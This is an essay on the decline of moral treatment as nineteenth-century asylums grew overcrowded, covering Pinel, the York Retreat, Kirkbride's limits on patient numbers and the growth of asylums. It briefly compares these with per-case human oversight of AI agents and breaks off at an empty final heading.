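# The decline of moral treatment in overcrowded asylums, and what it suggests for human oversight of AI systems one case at a time

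## What moral treatment was, and what it has to do with supervising AI

Moral treatment was a way of caring for the insane that took shape in France and England in the 1790s and spread through the asylums of Britain and the United States over the next half-century. Its practitioners relied on kindness, occupation, a daily routine and the personal influence of the people in charge. They gave up chains, and many of them came to expect little from bleeding and purging. The method depended on staff who knew each patient and watched each one closely. Many of the asylums that adopted it later grew from dozens of patients to thousands, and by 1900 little of it remained. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar question, because companies and lawmakers often want a person to check what an AI system does, one action at a time, while the number of actions keeps growing.

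For most of the eighteenth century, asylums worked more like prisons than hospitals. *The Probable Good*, a history of the Friends Asylum in Philadelphia, describes places where people lived in neglect after their families had abandoned them or the state had sentenced them. Where doctors did treat the insane, they tended to treat them in batches. At Bethlem Hospital in London, the surgeon bled the curable patients around the beginning of June and again in late July, and the staff gave them four or five emetics every spring. The hospital's own apothecary found no evidence in his casebook that the emetics had helped. Bethlem's keepers also had orders to examine the feet of every closely confined patient morning and evening in cold weather, because the flesh so often died. Samuel Tuke took these details from what Bethlem's medical men had published, and in *Description of the Retreat* (1813)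 he objected as much to the failure to distinguish between patients as to the cruelty.

### Paris and York

In Paris, insane patients usually went first to a general hospital, the Hôtel-Dieu, where they spent about three months strapped to their beds while doctors bled and purged them. The hospital then sent those who had not recovered to huge public hospices as incurable, the men to Bicêtre and the women to the Salpêtrière. The superintendent of the insane at Bicêtre was Jean-Baptiste Pussin, a former tanner who had first come there in 1771 as an invalid. Philippe Pinel, a physician, arrived in 1793 and learned a good deal from him. In December 1794 Pinel read a paper to a learned society, explaining his "psychologic treatment" and appealing to the revolutionary government to build decent asylums. The article *Philippe Pinel's "Memoir on Madness" of December 11, 1794* gives the first English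 translation.

Pussin removed the chains from patients at Bicêtre after Pinel had left for the Salpêtrière, and Pinel followed his example there three years later. Popular history credits Pinel, but Pinel himself credited Pussin in his *Medico-Philosophical Treatise on Mental Alienation* (1809; English edition 2020). He dates the event to the spring of 1798, though historians put it a year earlier. Pussin released forty men. One had worn irons for thirty-six years and another for forty-five, and a man who had spent eighteen years chained at the back of a dark cell cried out with joy at the sunlight. The men walked about the courtyards in strait-jackets and were loose in their cells at night. While chained, they had lashed out at anyone within reach, but Pinel noticed that injuries to staff stopped after their release. He concluded that the chains had caused much of the fury that seemed to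 justify them.

The English movement began separately, among the Quakers, a Protestant group. According to Samuel Tuke, the idea came in 1791, when a Quaker woman died in an asylum near York a few weeks after her admission. Her family lived far away and had asked local Quakers to visit her, but the staff had turned them away. William Tuke, a tea merchant and Samuel's grandfather, persuaded the Quakers to found their own asylum, and the York Retreat opened in 1796. The founders planned it for thirty patients. Sewell, in *The York Retreat*, gives the ratio as one staff member for every ten patients.

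The word "moral" had two senses. Pinel's *traitement moral* meant treatment that worked on the mind and emotions, as opposed to drugs and bleeding. His modern translators mostly write "mental treatment" and caution readers against the ethical meaning. Samuel Tuke also used the word to mean the opposite of "medical". The Retreat's first physician had thoroughly tried bleeding, blisters and purges and decided that they did very little. But the Quakers meant something ethical too. They believed that a part of God, the "Inner Light", survived in every person however disordered, and they wanted patients to recover self-command, which they regarded as a virtue as well as a sign of health.

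### A day at the Retreat

Patients got up at seven in summer and eight in winter. Nearly all had their own bedroom. Attendants, the ward workers who spent the day with the patients, could look in quietly through a small wicket in the door. Breakfast was milk and bread or porridge. Dinner was meat and pudding five days a week. In the afternoon the men had bread and beer, and the women had tea or coffee. Most patients went to bed at eight after a light supper, but convalescents could sit up with the household.

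Work filled much of the day. Women sewed, knitted and helped in the house, and some of the men worked in the garden. Anyone without a useful job could read, write, draw, or play ball, chess or draughts. The attendants steered melancholy patients toward active pursuits and excitable ones toward sedentary ones, and they sometimes took pen and paper away from patients who wrote only about their delusions. Tuke thought regular employment did more than anything else to help patients restrain themselves.

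Conversation was also a large part of the treatment. George Jepson, the superintendent and house apothecary, did not argue with patients about their delusions, because arguing seemed to strengthen them. Instead, he talked to patients about what they knew, such as farming with farmers. Tuke heard one of the most disturbed patients in the house, a former grazier, give sensible directions for treating a sick cow. The woman who ran the female side gave tea parties, where the patients wore their best clothes and tried to outdo one another in politeness. On Sunday afternoons Jepson read the Bible to most of the household.

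A system of rewards lay behind these courtesies. The staff grouped patients by how orderly their behaviour was, and told each newcomer that his treatment would depend largely on his conduct. Tuke acknowledged that this worked partly through fear, which he thought useful in the moderate degree to which everyone else feels it under the law. He rated the desire for esteem higher. A patient who found that others respected him would not want to lose that respect. Michel Foucault later described the whole arrangement as a subtler kind of oppression. The building's design also disguised the confinement. The window bars were cast-iron frames that looked like ordinary sashes, and Sewell notes that a deep pit served as a perimeter wall.

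Jepson still used the strait-waistcoat, leather arm-straps, solitary confinement in a darkened room, and a webbing harness that held suicidal patients in bed at night. When a patient would not eat and persuasion had failed, attendants levered the patient's teeth apart with a door key and fed them from a spoon. Tuke reports that in a year when the house held about sixty-four patients, an average of no more than four were under restraint or in seclusion at any one time. Attendants needed the superintendents' permission to impose any of this as a punishment or to change a patient's usual treatment. Tuke's reason was that an attendant who could not use force on his own authority had to earn the patient's good opinion.

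Tuke was the founder's grandson and took most of his facts from Jepson, so his account is friendly, but he described failures as well as successes. One success was an enormous man who came to the Retreat in manacles. His previous keepers had chained him so constantly that his clothes fastened with strings, which let them change his clothes without unlocking him. The staff took off the irons and sat him down to supper with the superintendents. Whenever he later shouted and threatened, the attendants wanted to put him in the strait-waistcoat, but Jepson would go to his room and sit beside him until the rage passed. The man was usually better for several days afterward. He recovered and went home in about four months.

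The failure involved a gardener with severe melancholia who believed that he had no heart, lungs or blood. Steady work in the garden helped him more than anything else. Jepson had noticed this and worked alongside him when he could, but he had too much else to do. The Retreat's own gardener was jealous of the man's skill and neglected him, and the man could not pay for an attendant of his own. The patient declined and died in the house some years later. Jepson told Tuke more than once how much he regretted it.

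Pinel's hospice, which held about three hundred insane women, depended just as heavily on one person, the superintendent, and its methods were rougher. Pinel describes a woman who tore up her bedding and hit the servants, and who grew calmer under the superintendent's eye. When he fell ill for twelve days, she immediately went back to her old habits. On his return he had her put in a strait-jacket under a cold shower and spoke to her in a way meant to terrify her. She wept for nearly two hours, and after some months of good health she went home to her family. Pinel told the story to show that the method worked, but it also suggests that the rest of the staff could do little of it without the superintendent.

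### From a Quaker house to public policy

Samuel Tuke's book spread the Retreat's example in England and the United States. A biography of Tuke, quoted by the University of York, counts among the book's first results the reform of the York Asylum, which had become a cruel prison that made illicit money for its physician. According to Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *York Retreat*, English asylums widely adopted moral treatment from the late 1830s, beginning at Hanwell. In 1845 a new law required every county to open a public asylum, chiefly for paupers, and the designers used the Retreat as their model. Tuke's book was published in Philadelphia in the same year as in England, and Quakers there opened the Friends Asylum in 1817. Other private asylums followed in Boston, New York and Hartford, and then the states began to build their own. Dorothea Dix, a Boston schoolteacher who had met Tuke in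 England, began teaching a Sunday class in a local jail in 1841 and found insane people locked up there in dreadful conditions. She spent forty years lobbying legislatures and helped to found thirty-two state hospitals. American asylums put a physician, the medical superintendent, in charge of everything and made him answerable for every patient. The most influential superintendent, Thomas Story Kirkbride of Philadelphia, had trained at the Friends Asylum. According to *The Probable Good*, he and his senior doctors visited each patient every day and returned in the evening to talk with those who seemed most likely to recover.

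### Models, instances and agents

A model is a trained AI system. A chatbot's model is a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, tools and conversation. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, each on a different task. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, whereas a plain chatbot only answers.

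Case-by-case oversight means that a person examines each output or action, or each one that a filter has flagged, before or soon after it takes effect. Suppose a shop lets an agent answer complaints and pay refunds. The manager could require an employee to approve each refund before the agent pays it, which engineers call having a human in the loop. She could let the refunds go out while an employee watches them on a screen, ready to halt the agent, which puts the human on the loop. Or she could leave the agent unsupervised all week and audit its refunds on Friday, which puts the human after the loop. Approval can stop a mistake before it happens, but the agent has to wait. Watching helps only if the employee notices the mistake in time. An audit comes too late to prevent the mistake, and it repairs the damage only if someone can still undo it, as a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent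 payment.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object to calling all of this "oversight". They define control as the technical and operational measures that people take before or while a system runs, in order to prevent failures. They define oversight as review after the fact, or work on policy and governance, usually to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. By these definitions, the approval button is control and the Friday audit is oversight. The employee at the screen exercises oversight by watching the agent and control by halting it. They acknowledge that the classification is partly a management decision. For example, an inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as part of the line or as a separate check on it. The distinction is useful because "a human oversees the system" can mean that someone will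 prevent the harm or only that someone will review it afterwards. The EU AI Act, like everyday speech, uses "human oversight" for both, and case-by-case oversight in this broad sense covers all three of the manager's options.

Manheim and Homewood come close to Tuke when they argue that nobody can oversee a system without understanding it well enough to recognise when it has failed. A person whose whole job is to approve decisions a computer has already made may add only "a veneer of human oversight". They give the example of an AI system that edits a large computer program. Often even the programmers who maintain the program cannot tell what a given change will do, so watching the changes is of little use. They also distinguish errors that a reviewer misses through a slip, which a second reviewer may catch, from errors he misses because he did not understand what was in front of him, which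 further review of the same kind will not catch.

The comparison between asylums and AI is a conjecture, and there are obvious reasons to doubt it. One is that a person who reviews an AI agent's refunds isn't trying to cure the agent. But both kinds of supervision rely on knowing the particular case. Jepson knew that one patient would calm down if somebody sat with him and that another needed company in the garden, but with about sixty people in the house he could already act on only part of what he knew. A reviewer who approves an agent's action needs to know what the agent was asked to do, what it has done so far and what the action will change. If good supervision depends on such knowledge, what happens to it when the number of cases grows faster than the number of people who can know them?

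## How many patients one physician could know

The physicians who ran asylums in the nineteenth century believed that beyond a certain size of asylum the chief physician no longer knew his patients, and most of them put that size between 200 and 400 patients. Arlidge gave the reasons at length in *On the State of Lunacy and the Legal Provision for the Insane* (1859). He was an English doctor who had worked at Hanwell, the very large county asylum for Middlesex, and later at St Luke's Hospital in London, where he abolished mechanical restraint, as Myers recounts in *J. T. Arlidge (1822-1899)* (1995). Arlidge wrote that doctors had to treat insane people "as individuals, and not en masse".

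In practice this meant making many small decisions about each patient. On his way through the wards the superintendent calmed one patient and cheered up another. He heard complaints, and some patients told him troubles they would tell nobody else. He decided what each patient should eat and do, whom they should live with, and whether they needed restraint. When he saw a patient's state of mind change, he adjusted their work, amusements and surroundings to suit. So studying a patient once, on admission, wasn't enough. Recent cases in particular needed watching several times a day, because the right treatment could change from one week to the next.

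Official bodies reasoned the same way. An 1855 Massachusetts commission, quoted by Arlidge, wanted the chief physician to know each patient personally, including what depressed or excited them, because otherwise he could not judge which medicine or personal influence was likely to help. The Commissioners in Lunacy, who inspected English asylums, wrote in 1857 that few things did as much for a cure as "vigilant observation of individual peculiarities". Physical illness was another reason for a physician to observe patients closely. A deeply melancholic patient might never complain of a fatal disease, and Arlidge thought an untrained person would probably miss the signs.

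Much of asylum life did not depend on this kind of knowledge. Arlidge admitted that asylums of a thousand patients fed and lodged people decently, kept them busy and entertained them, and that someone with no medical training could organise all of this nearly as well as a doctor. He complained that public enthusiasm for moral treatment, understood in this loose way, had convinced the magistrates who governed county asylums that physicians were "rather ornamental than essential". Maximilian Jacobi, who directed the asylum at Siegburg in Germany, also thought the farm, the household and the patients' domestic care could run perfectly well with four or six hundred people. He set his limit at two hundred because he believed one man had to be responsible for their treatment as patients.

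### One man's work

Arlidge listed that doctor's duties. He had to learn every patient's mental, moral and bodily condition, prescribe treatment, and diagnose new diseases and follow their course. He had to see that patients got their medicines, order their food, and feed those who were trying to starve themselves. He also dealt with accidents and sanitation, sorted the patients into wards, and chose their work and recreation. He kept the case histories, performed and wrote up post-mortem examinations, and checked that the attendants followed his instructions. Arlidge was sure that one doctor could not do all this for several hundred people, even if he had nothing else to do.

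The superintendent also had other duties. Jacobi lists control of all the officers and servants, the household accounts, letters and consultations, as well as a duty to science to record what he observed and a duty to keep improving himself "as a man and a philosopher". The American superintendents gave the position as much responsibility. Wilkins's *Insanity and Insane Asylums* (1871), a report to the governor of California, reprints the rules that their association adopted in 1853. The superintendent was to have entire control of the patients' medical, moral and dietary treatment, hire and dismiss everyone who cared for them, and direct every department of the hospital.

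Most of these writers ruled out appointing more than one superintendent. Jacobi wanted one mind to "pervade the whole establishment". Jean-Baptiste Parchappe, an inspector of French asylums, thought that dividing the medical direction between equals damaged the unity of purpose that patients needed, and the English Commissioners said experience had shown that divided responsibility was harmful. Assistants were welcome as long as they remained subordinate to the chief. A large asylum can hire more physicians so that every patient has one who knows him, but if that physician must also be the chief, the asylum can hold only as many patients as the chief can know.

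The second belief is the weaker of the two. Arlidge himself conceded that attendants learned a lot about the character and habits of the people on their wards. He didn't trust them with medical judgment, since most had come to the job untrained, after failing at or tiring of another. But his concession means that when the chief of a big asylum lost his knowledge of the patients, some of it remained with the attendants, who had little authority to act on it.

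### The limits they proposed

Arlidge collected the published opinions of English, American and continental authorities. The table below lists the main ones, and the Illinois State Commissioners of Public Charities' *Provision for the Insane in the United States* (1885) prints the American rule in full.

| Authority | Most patients in one asylum | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobi, Germany | 200 | One director must govern the house and treat every patient |
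| Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy, England, 1844 | 250, preferably 200 | Applies to asylums for curable patients |
| American superintendents, 1851 | 250, preferably 200 | The highest number that doctors can properly treat in one building |
| Parchappe, France, 1853 | 400, with a minimum of 200 | Above 400 the asylum still saves money, but its medical usefulness suffers |
| Guislain, Belgium | 300 to 350 | Larger numbers excite the patients and make the asylum hard or impossible to manage |

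Arlidge claimed that experts unanimously condemned very large asylums, and he seems to have been right. They agreed less about how large an asylum should be. Much of the difference came from the mix of patients. Chronic patients, whom doctors judged unlikely to recover, needed less of the physician's time than those who had recently fallen ill. Guillaume Ferrus, another French inspector, would allow 150 patients, or at most 250, in an asylum for treatment. He would accept 400 or even 500 if many were incurable and the physician had enough help. Two German authorities, Roller and Damerow, preferred to put about 200 curable patients and up to 300 chronic ones in separate sections under one chief. Arlidge's own limit for an asylum of chronic patients was 600, three times what he thought right for recent cases.

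Several of them also thought that an asylum could be too small. Parchappe set a minimum of 200 patients because the cost per patient rose quickly below that number. Kirkbride, in Philadelphia, had a reason closer to moral treatment. He thought a hospital needed enough people to provide agreeable company for each class of patient, and enough income to pay for a variety of work and amusements.

### Kirkbride's daily visit

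Kirkbride gave the clearest account of how he chose a number. In *Remarks on the Construction and Arrangements of Hospitals for the Insane* (1847), he wrote that a hospital should never hold more patients than the chief medical officer can see at least once a day. He thought that doing this properly for 350 people in a state hospital would take "all the energies of any ordinary man". He considered 250 a better number, and 200 the most for private charitable hospitals, where fewer patients were incurable. He was also concerned for the superintendents, some of whom had damaged their health by attempting too much.

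He developed the rule in a handbook, *The Construction of Hospitals for the Insane*, which he published in 1854 and revised in 1880. At least half the patients in a full state hospital were usually chronic, and with that mixture the superintendent could properly visit at most about 250 while doing the rest of his job. The limit fell to 200 where many more of the cases were acute, and could rise somewhat where more were chronic. In the first edition, as Arlidge quotes it, the superintendent visits them "every day". The revised edition changes this to "every day, or nearly every day" but keeps the limit at 250. By then the American association had voted, by a bare majority, to allow 600 in some circumstances.

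Kirkbride divided the patients into small groups. His plan had eight wards for men and eight for women, so 250 patients averaged a little over fifteen to a ward. *The Construction of Hospitals for the Insane* explains that the number should vary with the patients, because attendants could manage twenty quiet, demented people as easily as fewer than ten highly excited ones. A single excitable patient could change the whole character of a peaceful ward within an hour. In a small ward, a violent patient could also leave his room for part of the day without joining a crowd of people in the same state, so the staff had less need to lock him up alone. Wards in the state hospitals that copied Kirkbride's design averaged about twenty-five patients, according to the Illinois State Commissioners of Public Charities.

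None of the experts expected the chief to work alone. Kirkbride wanted two assistant physicians under the chief for 250 patients, or about 83 patients per doctor, with one assistant also acting as apothecary. Jacobi wanted three doctors and a dispenser for 150 to 200 patients. The German asylum at Leubus had three doctors for 150, and the one at Illenau had three physicians and two junior doctors for 414. Parchappe thought two doctors and a dispenser were enough for up to 250. Arlidge asked for a superintendent and one assistant for 150 to 200 patients of all kinds. He thought the same two could care for 300 to 350 if all were chronic, and he wanted a second assistant and a dispenser for up to 600. Hanwell at the time had two medical officers for 1,020 patients.

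The American rules of 1853 required at least one attendant for every ten patients, the same as the ratio of staff to patients at the York Retreat. An asylum that doubled in size could keep to this rule by doubling its attendants, and it could also double its assistant physicians, but it would still have only one superintendent.

### A time budget

Kirkbride did not say how long a proper visit took, but his rule implies a simple sum. If the superintendent has a time *T* for his rounds each day and spends an average time *t* on each patient, then the number of patients he can see is

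*N* = *T* / *t*

Suppose the rounds take four hours, or 14,400 seconds. That is roughly half a working day, with the rest left for letters, accounts, staff and new admissions. Dividing the four hours by the number of patients gives the time for each one.

| Patients per superintendent | Time for each patient per day | Time for each patient per year |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (the Retreat in Tuke's time) | 3 minutes 45 seconds | about 23 hours |
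| 250 (Kirkbride's limit) | 58 seconds | almost 6 hours |
| 510 (half of Hanwell) | 28 seconds | almost 3 hours |
| 1,250 (a Middlesex proposal) | under 12 seconds | 70 minutes |

The last row is a real proposal from the 1850s, when the magistrates responsible for Colney Hatch, the second Middlesex asylum, seriously discussed whether one medical officer should supervise and direct 1,250 patients there. The table leaves out walking time. The building was nearly two-thirds of a mile long, so walking its length once took about thirteen minutes.

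A longer round would raise all of these times in proportion. If the round lasted eight hours instead of four, Kirkbride's superintendent would have almost two minutes for each patient and the man at Colney Hatch would have 23 seconds, still a ratio of five to one.

Even Kirkbride's limit leaves less than a minute a day, which sounds like very little for a treatment that depended on personal influence. But the superintendent did not have to divide his time equally. With two kinds of patient, the budget becomes

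*T* = *N*ₐ*t*ₐ + *N*꜀*t*꜀

where the first term covers the acute patients and the second the chronic ones. Kirkbride's two limits allow a rough guess at the difference between them. His figure of 250 assumed that about half were chronic. Suppose that his figure of 200 applied to a hospital where three-quarters were acute, a proportion he did not specify. Then 125 acute and 125 chronic patients would take up the same time as 150 acute and 50 chronic, and this works only if an acute patient takes three times as long as a chronic one. On a four-hour round, that is about 86 seconds for an acute patient and 29 for a chronic one.

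Knowledge of a patient also builds up over time. A superintendent who has seen a man every day for five years can learn more from a glance than a stranger could in half an hour, so a short visit may be enough for a long-stay patient, but not for a new one. This is why Arlidge thought the number of new admissions mattered as well as the number of beds, and why he considered a very large asylum worst for the patients with the best chance of recovery.

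The formula turns a limit on patients into a number of seconds, but it cannot show how many seconds a physician needs to notice that a melancholy patient has got worse. It also doesn't account for assistants. Three doctors making separate rounds can give every patient more attention, but each doctor knows a different part of the asylum unless they spend more time telling one another what they have seen.

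### What the numbers rested on

The experts' evidence was mostly their own experience. In 1847 Kirkbride based his views on nine years of living in institutions for the insane and on more than 1,200 cases. In the revised edition of *The Construction of Hospitals for the Insane* he could cite forty-two years and more than 8,000 patients. A physician who visits his patients every day learns how many visits he can manage before he starts to hurry, but his experience is much weaker evidence of what happens to patients whose physician hurries, or who see an assistant instead.

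The opinions were also less independent than a list of them suggests. Kirkbride wrote the American association's propositions himself, so its limit of 250 and his own count as one piece of evidence. His reputation helped the propositions gain acceptance. Wilkins, who had visited 149 asylums in America and Europe, told the governor that everyone accepted Kirkbride's opinions as the best authority. The most useful testimony came from other members of the association. According to the Massachusetts commission, nobody disputed the maximum of 250, but the superintendents of the largest hospitals thought it should be lower. They had seen the effects of larger numbers, though they also had the most to gain from a lighter load.

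A visitor's notes on Siegburg, published by the Museum of the Mind, record that Jacobi issued no reports and gave only general estimates. He estimated that no more than half of the patients admitted were cured, although the asylum aimed to take only curable patients. He also reported about sixteen deaths a year, or about 8 per cent. If that is a percentage of the patients in the house, Siegburg held about two hundred people, which was also the size Jacobi considered ideal for an asylum.

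Arlidge wrote that very large asylums cut recoveries to 20 or 30 per cent of patients, when other arrangements might bring them to 60 per cent or more. But small curative hospitals and county asylums took in different people. St Luke's turned away anyone with general paralysis, then incurable, while the county asylums had to accept the old and the dying. Arlidge reports that the Suffolk asylum admitted twelve people over seventy in 1852, three of them over eighty. A hospital that chooses its patients will discharge a larger share of them as recovered, whatever its size. Separating the effect of size from that of patient selection would have required comparing similar patients in small and large asylums, and Arlidge cites no such comparison.

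He had better evidence about money. The Commissioners in Lunacy published the weekly cost per patient in each county asylum, and the cost was highest in the asylums with the most patients. This undercut the usual argument for building large asylums. However, the largest were the two near London, where wages and prices may have been higher. The cost figures also don't measure how well a physician knew his patients.

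According to Myers, when the American physician Pliny Earle published a book against bloodletting, Arlidge agreed with the conclusion but harshly criticized how Earle had reached it. Arlidge's own case for small asylums has a similar weakness. His argument that some limit exists is strong, because a physician has only so many hours in a day and the treatment took time with each patient. But the figure of 200 or 250 patients is an estimate by people who had done the work, and they could reasonably have settled on 150 or 350 instead.

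## Why asylums grew past the limit

English asylums began to pass these limits before most of the experts had written them down. Middlesex built Hanwell for 500 patients in 1831, twice the maximum that the American superintendents adopted twenty years later, and by 1900 even 500 was well below the average. Historic England's *The Growth of the Asylum* puts the average asylum at 115 patients in 1806, and the Open University's *The rise of the asylum* puts county and borough asylums at over 800 by 1890. For later years, ministers gave Parliament the national totals, which appear in its official record, Hansard (1925) and Hansard (1935). Dividing patients by institutions gives these averages:

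| Year | Patients in local authority asylums | Asylums | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 74,004 | 79 | 937 |
| 1914 | 105,504 | 97 | 1,088 |
| 1925 | 105,399 | 97 | 1,087 |
| 1933 | 122,629 | 99 | 1,239 |

Historic England's figure for 1900 is a little higher, at over 1,000. The figure for 1806 describes a different set of institutions, because Parliament did not let counties build asylums until 1808. The first county asylums later became huge, but Murphy's *The administration of insanity in England 1800 to 1870* reports that they usually started out smaller than the private madhouses where parishes already sent their poor.

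American hospitals grew in much the same way. Founders often planned the early ones for only 100 to 200 patients, according to *Rethinking Deinstitutionalization* by drstevepsychiatry, which draws on the historian Gerald Grob. Between 1850 and 1900 the US population grew by about 230 per cent, while the number of people in institutions for mental illness grew by more than 1,000 per cent. New Jersey's state hospital at Morris Plains, which followed Kirkbride's plan, opened in 1876 with 600 beds and eventually had 7,764.

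### How a steady intake fills a building

An asylum can outgrow its building even if it admits the same number of people every year. Suppose it takes in 100 patients a year. Sixty of them leave after six months on average, and the other forty stay for an average of ten years. In the long run, the number of residents of each kind equals the yearly arrivals multiplied by the average stay in years:

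*N* = (60 × ½) + (40 × 10) = 30 + 400 = 430

Most people who enter this asylum leave fairly soon, but at any given time only 30 of its 430 residents are recent cases.

The number of long-stay patients builds up over years. If a tenth of them die or leave each year, which gives the average stay of ten years, there are 400 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ) of them after *t* years.

| End of year | Long-stay patients | All patients | Share who are recent cases |
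|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 43% |
| 4 | 138 | 168 | 18% |
| 8 | 228 | 258 | 12% |
| 16 | 326 | 356 | 8% |
| 30 | 383 | 413 | 7% |

An asylum with Kirkbride's 250 beds therefore fills in about eight years, or five and a half if all forty stay exactly ten years. It then has to build, crowd its wards or turn people away. If it stays at 250 and the mix of patients doesn't change, it can eventually admit only 58 people a year instead of 100. Many of the 42 it refuses each year would have recovered within months.

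The national figures for the 1850s fit this pattern. Arlidge found that asylums in England and Wales admitted 7,649 patients in 1854 and 7,895 in 1857, with slightly lower numbers in between. Yet the number of patients living in them rose from 17,412 in 1853 to 22,310 in 1858, or about 980 a year. He concluded that new cases of insanity were only slightly more numerous than population growth would explain, and that the asylums were mostly accumulating chronic patients.

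Stays were also split between short and long. Murphy cites a study of the Buckinghamshire asylum by the historian David Wright, who found that about half the patients eventually went home, three-quarters of them within a year. Patients who did not leave early mostly stayed until they died. *The Prevalence of Lunacy in England and Wales* (1902) reports that slightly under 10 per cent of the country's asylum patients died in 1901, so ten years is a reasonable guess for how long these patients stayed.

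The New York state asylum at Utica kept its numbers down for a time by sending patients away. It opened in January 1843 and admitted 4,313 people in twelve years, but had only 450 at the end of 1854. *Editorial Department*, a March 1855 notice of the asylum's annual report, records that 1,789 of the others were discharged as recovered, 695 as improved and 868 as unimproved, and that 511 died. New York law provided for treatment in an asylum only while a patient seemed likely to recover. If Utica had kept all 868 unimproved patients and lost a tenth of them each year, it would have had more than 900 patients instead of 450.

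John Gray, the superintendent at Utica, hated the asylum's policy of sending at least fifty demented patients to county poorhouses every year. He thought these patients needed one attendant for every six. One poorhouse had kept a former Utica patient chained to the floor of his cell for more than a year without clothes or bedding, and the man who looked after him carried a cowhide whip. The patient later returned to Utica, where Gray described him as "quiet and comfortable". Utica had limited its size partly by sending chronic patients to people who could not care for them, but it still held well over Kirkbride's limit of 250 patients.

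### Who arrived, and how late

In England the officials who ran poor relief had a large say in who entered an asylum. They also ran the workhouses, which housed the destitute. Local property taxes, called "rates", paid for both institutions. Since a week in a workhouse seemed cheaper than a week in an asylum, officials tended to keep the quiet patients in the workhouse and send the violent, the incontinent and the very ill to the asylum. Arlidge called this a system of "clearance". An article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, also complained that workhouses kept insane paupers during the first weeks, when most could be cured, and gave them up once a cure was nearly impossible. The ratepayers then supported many of them for life.

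Arlidge collected protests from the superintendents who received these people. At the asylum for Bedfordshire, Hertfordshire and Huntingdonshire, 12 of 111 new patients died within three months, five of them within a fortnight. A man taken to the Derbyshire asylum died eight hours after he arrived. The superintendent in Somerset wrote that asylums were "sinking down to be mere auxiliaries to workhouses".

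Dr Huxley, who ran the Kent asylum, listed at least twelve people in his report for 1857–58 who should never have come. Seven were between 70 and 82 years old, three were children of six, eight and ten, and two were other adults. One of the children had chorea, a disorder that causes involuntary movements, and somebody had apparently mistaken it for mania. Huxley also described a man whose only symptom was an angry threat he had made under provocation. The man seemed sane and was waiting for the next discharge day. Other patients had been delirious with drink and were nearly well by the time they reached the asylum. Huxley blamed poverty for the admission of the old, because better-off families did not send their elderly relatives away for being forgetful and difficult. He warned that such admissions helped to force asylums to "a size inconsistent with their best management".

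The dying and the drunk took up a lot of the staff's time, but they did not fill many beds for long. A curable patient who arrived too late and then stayed for ten years occupied a bed forty times as long as a patient who died after three months. If Arlidge and the superintendents were right that early treatment usually worked, delay in the workhouses did far more to fill the asylums than the dying and drunk patients whose admission shocked them most.

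In Lancashire during the 1850s, asylum doctors also urged workhouses to hand over all their insane inmates, including those with little chance of improvement (Cox and Marland, 2015, *‘A Burden on the County’*). The new asylum at Rainhill, near Liverpool, opened in 1851 and was reporting overcrowded rooms by 1856. Irish migrants, many of them destitute after the famine, soon made up half of its admissions, and they were less likely than other patients to go home to their families. By the end of the century, the Lancashire superintendents were complaining that workhouses dumped chronic patients on them.

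New buildings also drew in patients. Arlidge observed that opening an asylum always brought an unexpected influx, partly because officials moved people there from workhouses and private madhouses. In 1862, *The State of Lunacy in Great Britain* estimated that English county asylums had room for about 23,000 patients and would be full again in about three years.

### The Middlesex dispute

Middlesex, which then took in much of London, had this problem on the largest scale. Hanwell was full two years after it opened. Two years later it had 100 patients too many, and two years after that the county enlarged it to hold 300 more. The county then built Colney Hatch for 1,200 patients. Before it opened in 1851, an item headed *Miscellaneous* put the county's pauper lunatics at 2,400 and predicted that they would outnumber the places in both asylums within a few years. By the end of 1856, more than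 1,100 of the county's insane paupers had no place in either.

The Commissioners in Lunacy proposed a third asylum, a plain, cheap building for patients who were unlikely to recover, which would free Hanwell and Colney Hatch to treat new cases. They objected to enlarging the existing asylums because they thought that no doctor could treat so many patients properly, that a large staff was wasteful when no one person could supervise it, and that neither site had enough land.

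The county magistrates wanted to extend the two asylums instead. They did not really dispute the general case against size, but replied that new cases among London's paupers were mostly incurable anyway, so there was little point in making room for curable ones. *Household Words* saw no reason why madness should be worse in London than in Birmingham, and suspected that the workhouses were holding recent cases back. Both sides could have been right, because a patient who was curable in the workhouse might be incurable by the time he reached Colney Hatch. In that case, a third asylum would have done little good unless the workhouses also sent patients sooner.

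The steward of Colney Hatch drew up a plan to extend it, arguing that extra storeys and short new wings would add many beds without making the doctor walk much farther. The magistrates won over the Home Secretary, and the county enlarged Hanwell to more than 1,600 beds and Colney Hatch to nearly 2,100. The inspectors could only advise, since the magistrates controlled the building and had to justify the cost to ratepayers.

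### Were large asylums cheaper?

The magistrates' best argument was that a thousand people could share one kitchen, one laundry and one set of senior officers. The Commissioners reported the highest weekly costs in the big asylums near London, but these figures could not establish whether size saved money. Arlidge argued that a bigger staff needs more people to supervise it. Once the superintendent could no longer watch all the attendants himself, he needed a head attendant on higher wages, and then a more senior officer above him. Arlidge cited "very competent persons" who believed that officers and servants for 1,000 patients cost more than twice as much as for 500. But even Parchappe expected the savings to continue past his limit of 400.

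Weekly costs also leave out the buildings. Arlidge estimated from Colney Hatch that it cost about £300 to provide a place in an asylum and £30 a year to keep a patient in it. The number of pauper patients in asylums and private madhouses grew by about 918 a year between 1853 and 1858. To house them in asylums of 250, the counties would have had to open nearly four every year, at an annual cost of about £275,000. New York State faced the same problem in 1901, when it was adding 700 insane people a year, according to *Lunacy Work in London and in New York* (1901), enough to fill almost three hospitals of Kirkbride's size.

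Adding a wing was probably cheaper than building a new asylum, even if simpler buildings could halve the cost, as Arlidge believed they could, at least for chronic patients. A county that extended its asylum did not need to buy another estate or build another chapel and kitchen. *Annotations*, a column from 1890, describes counties that put off building and had to board their patients elsewhere. Another county's asylum charged them fourteen shillings a week for each patient, and a private one could charge nineteen or more. Those bills gave magistrates a sensible reason to extend the asylum they already had.

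Arlidge had a better objection, that the real cost of a patient depends on how long he stays. At £30 a year, someone who recovers in six months costs the county £15, and someone who stays for ten years costs £300. Take the asylum with 100 admissions a year, and suppose that a larger building cuts the yearly cost of each patient by a tenth but causes five more people in every hundred to become long-stay patients. The number of residents then rises from 430 to about 478, which cancels the saving. So even if the magistrates were right about the weekly cost, they could still have lost money if size reduced recoveries by a few percentage points, and neither side had figures to show whether it did.

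### Why did confinement keep rising?

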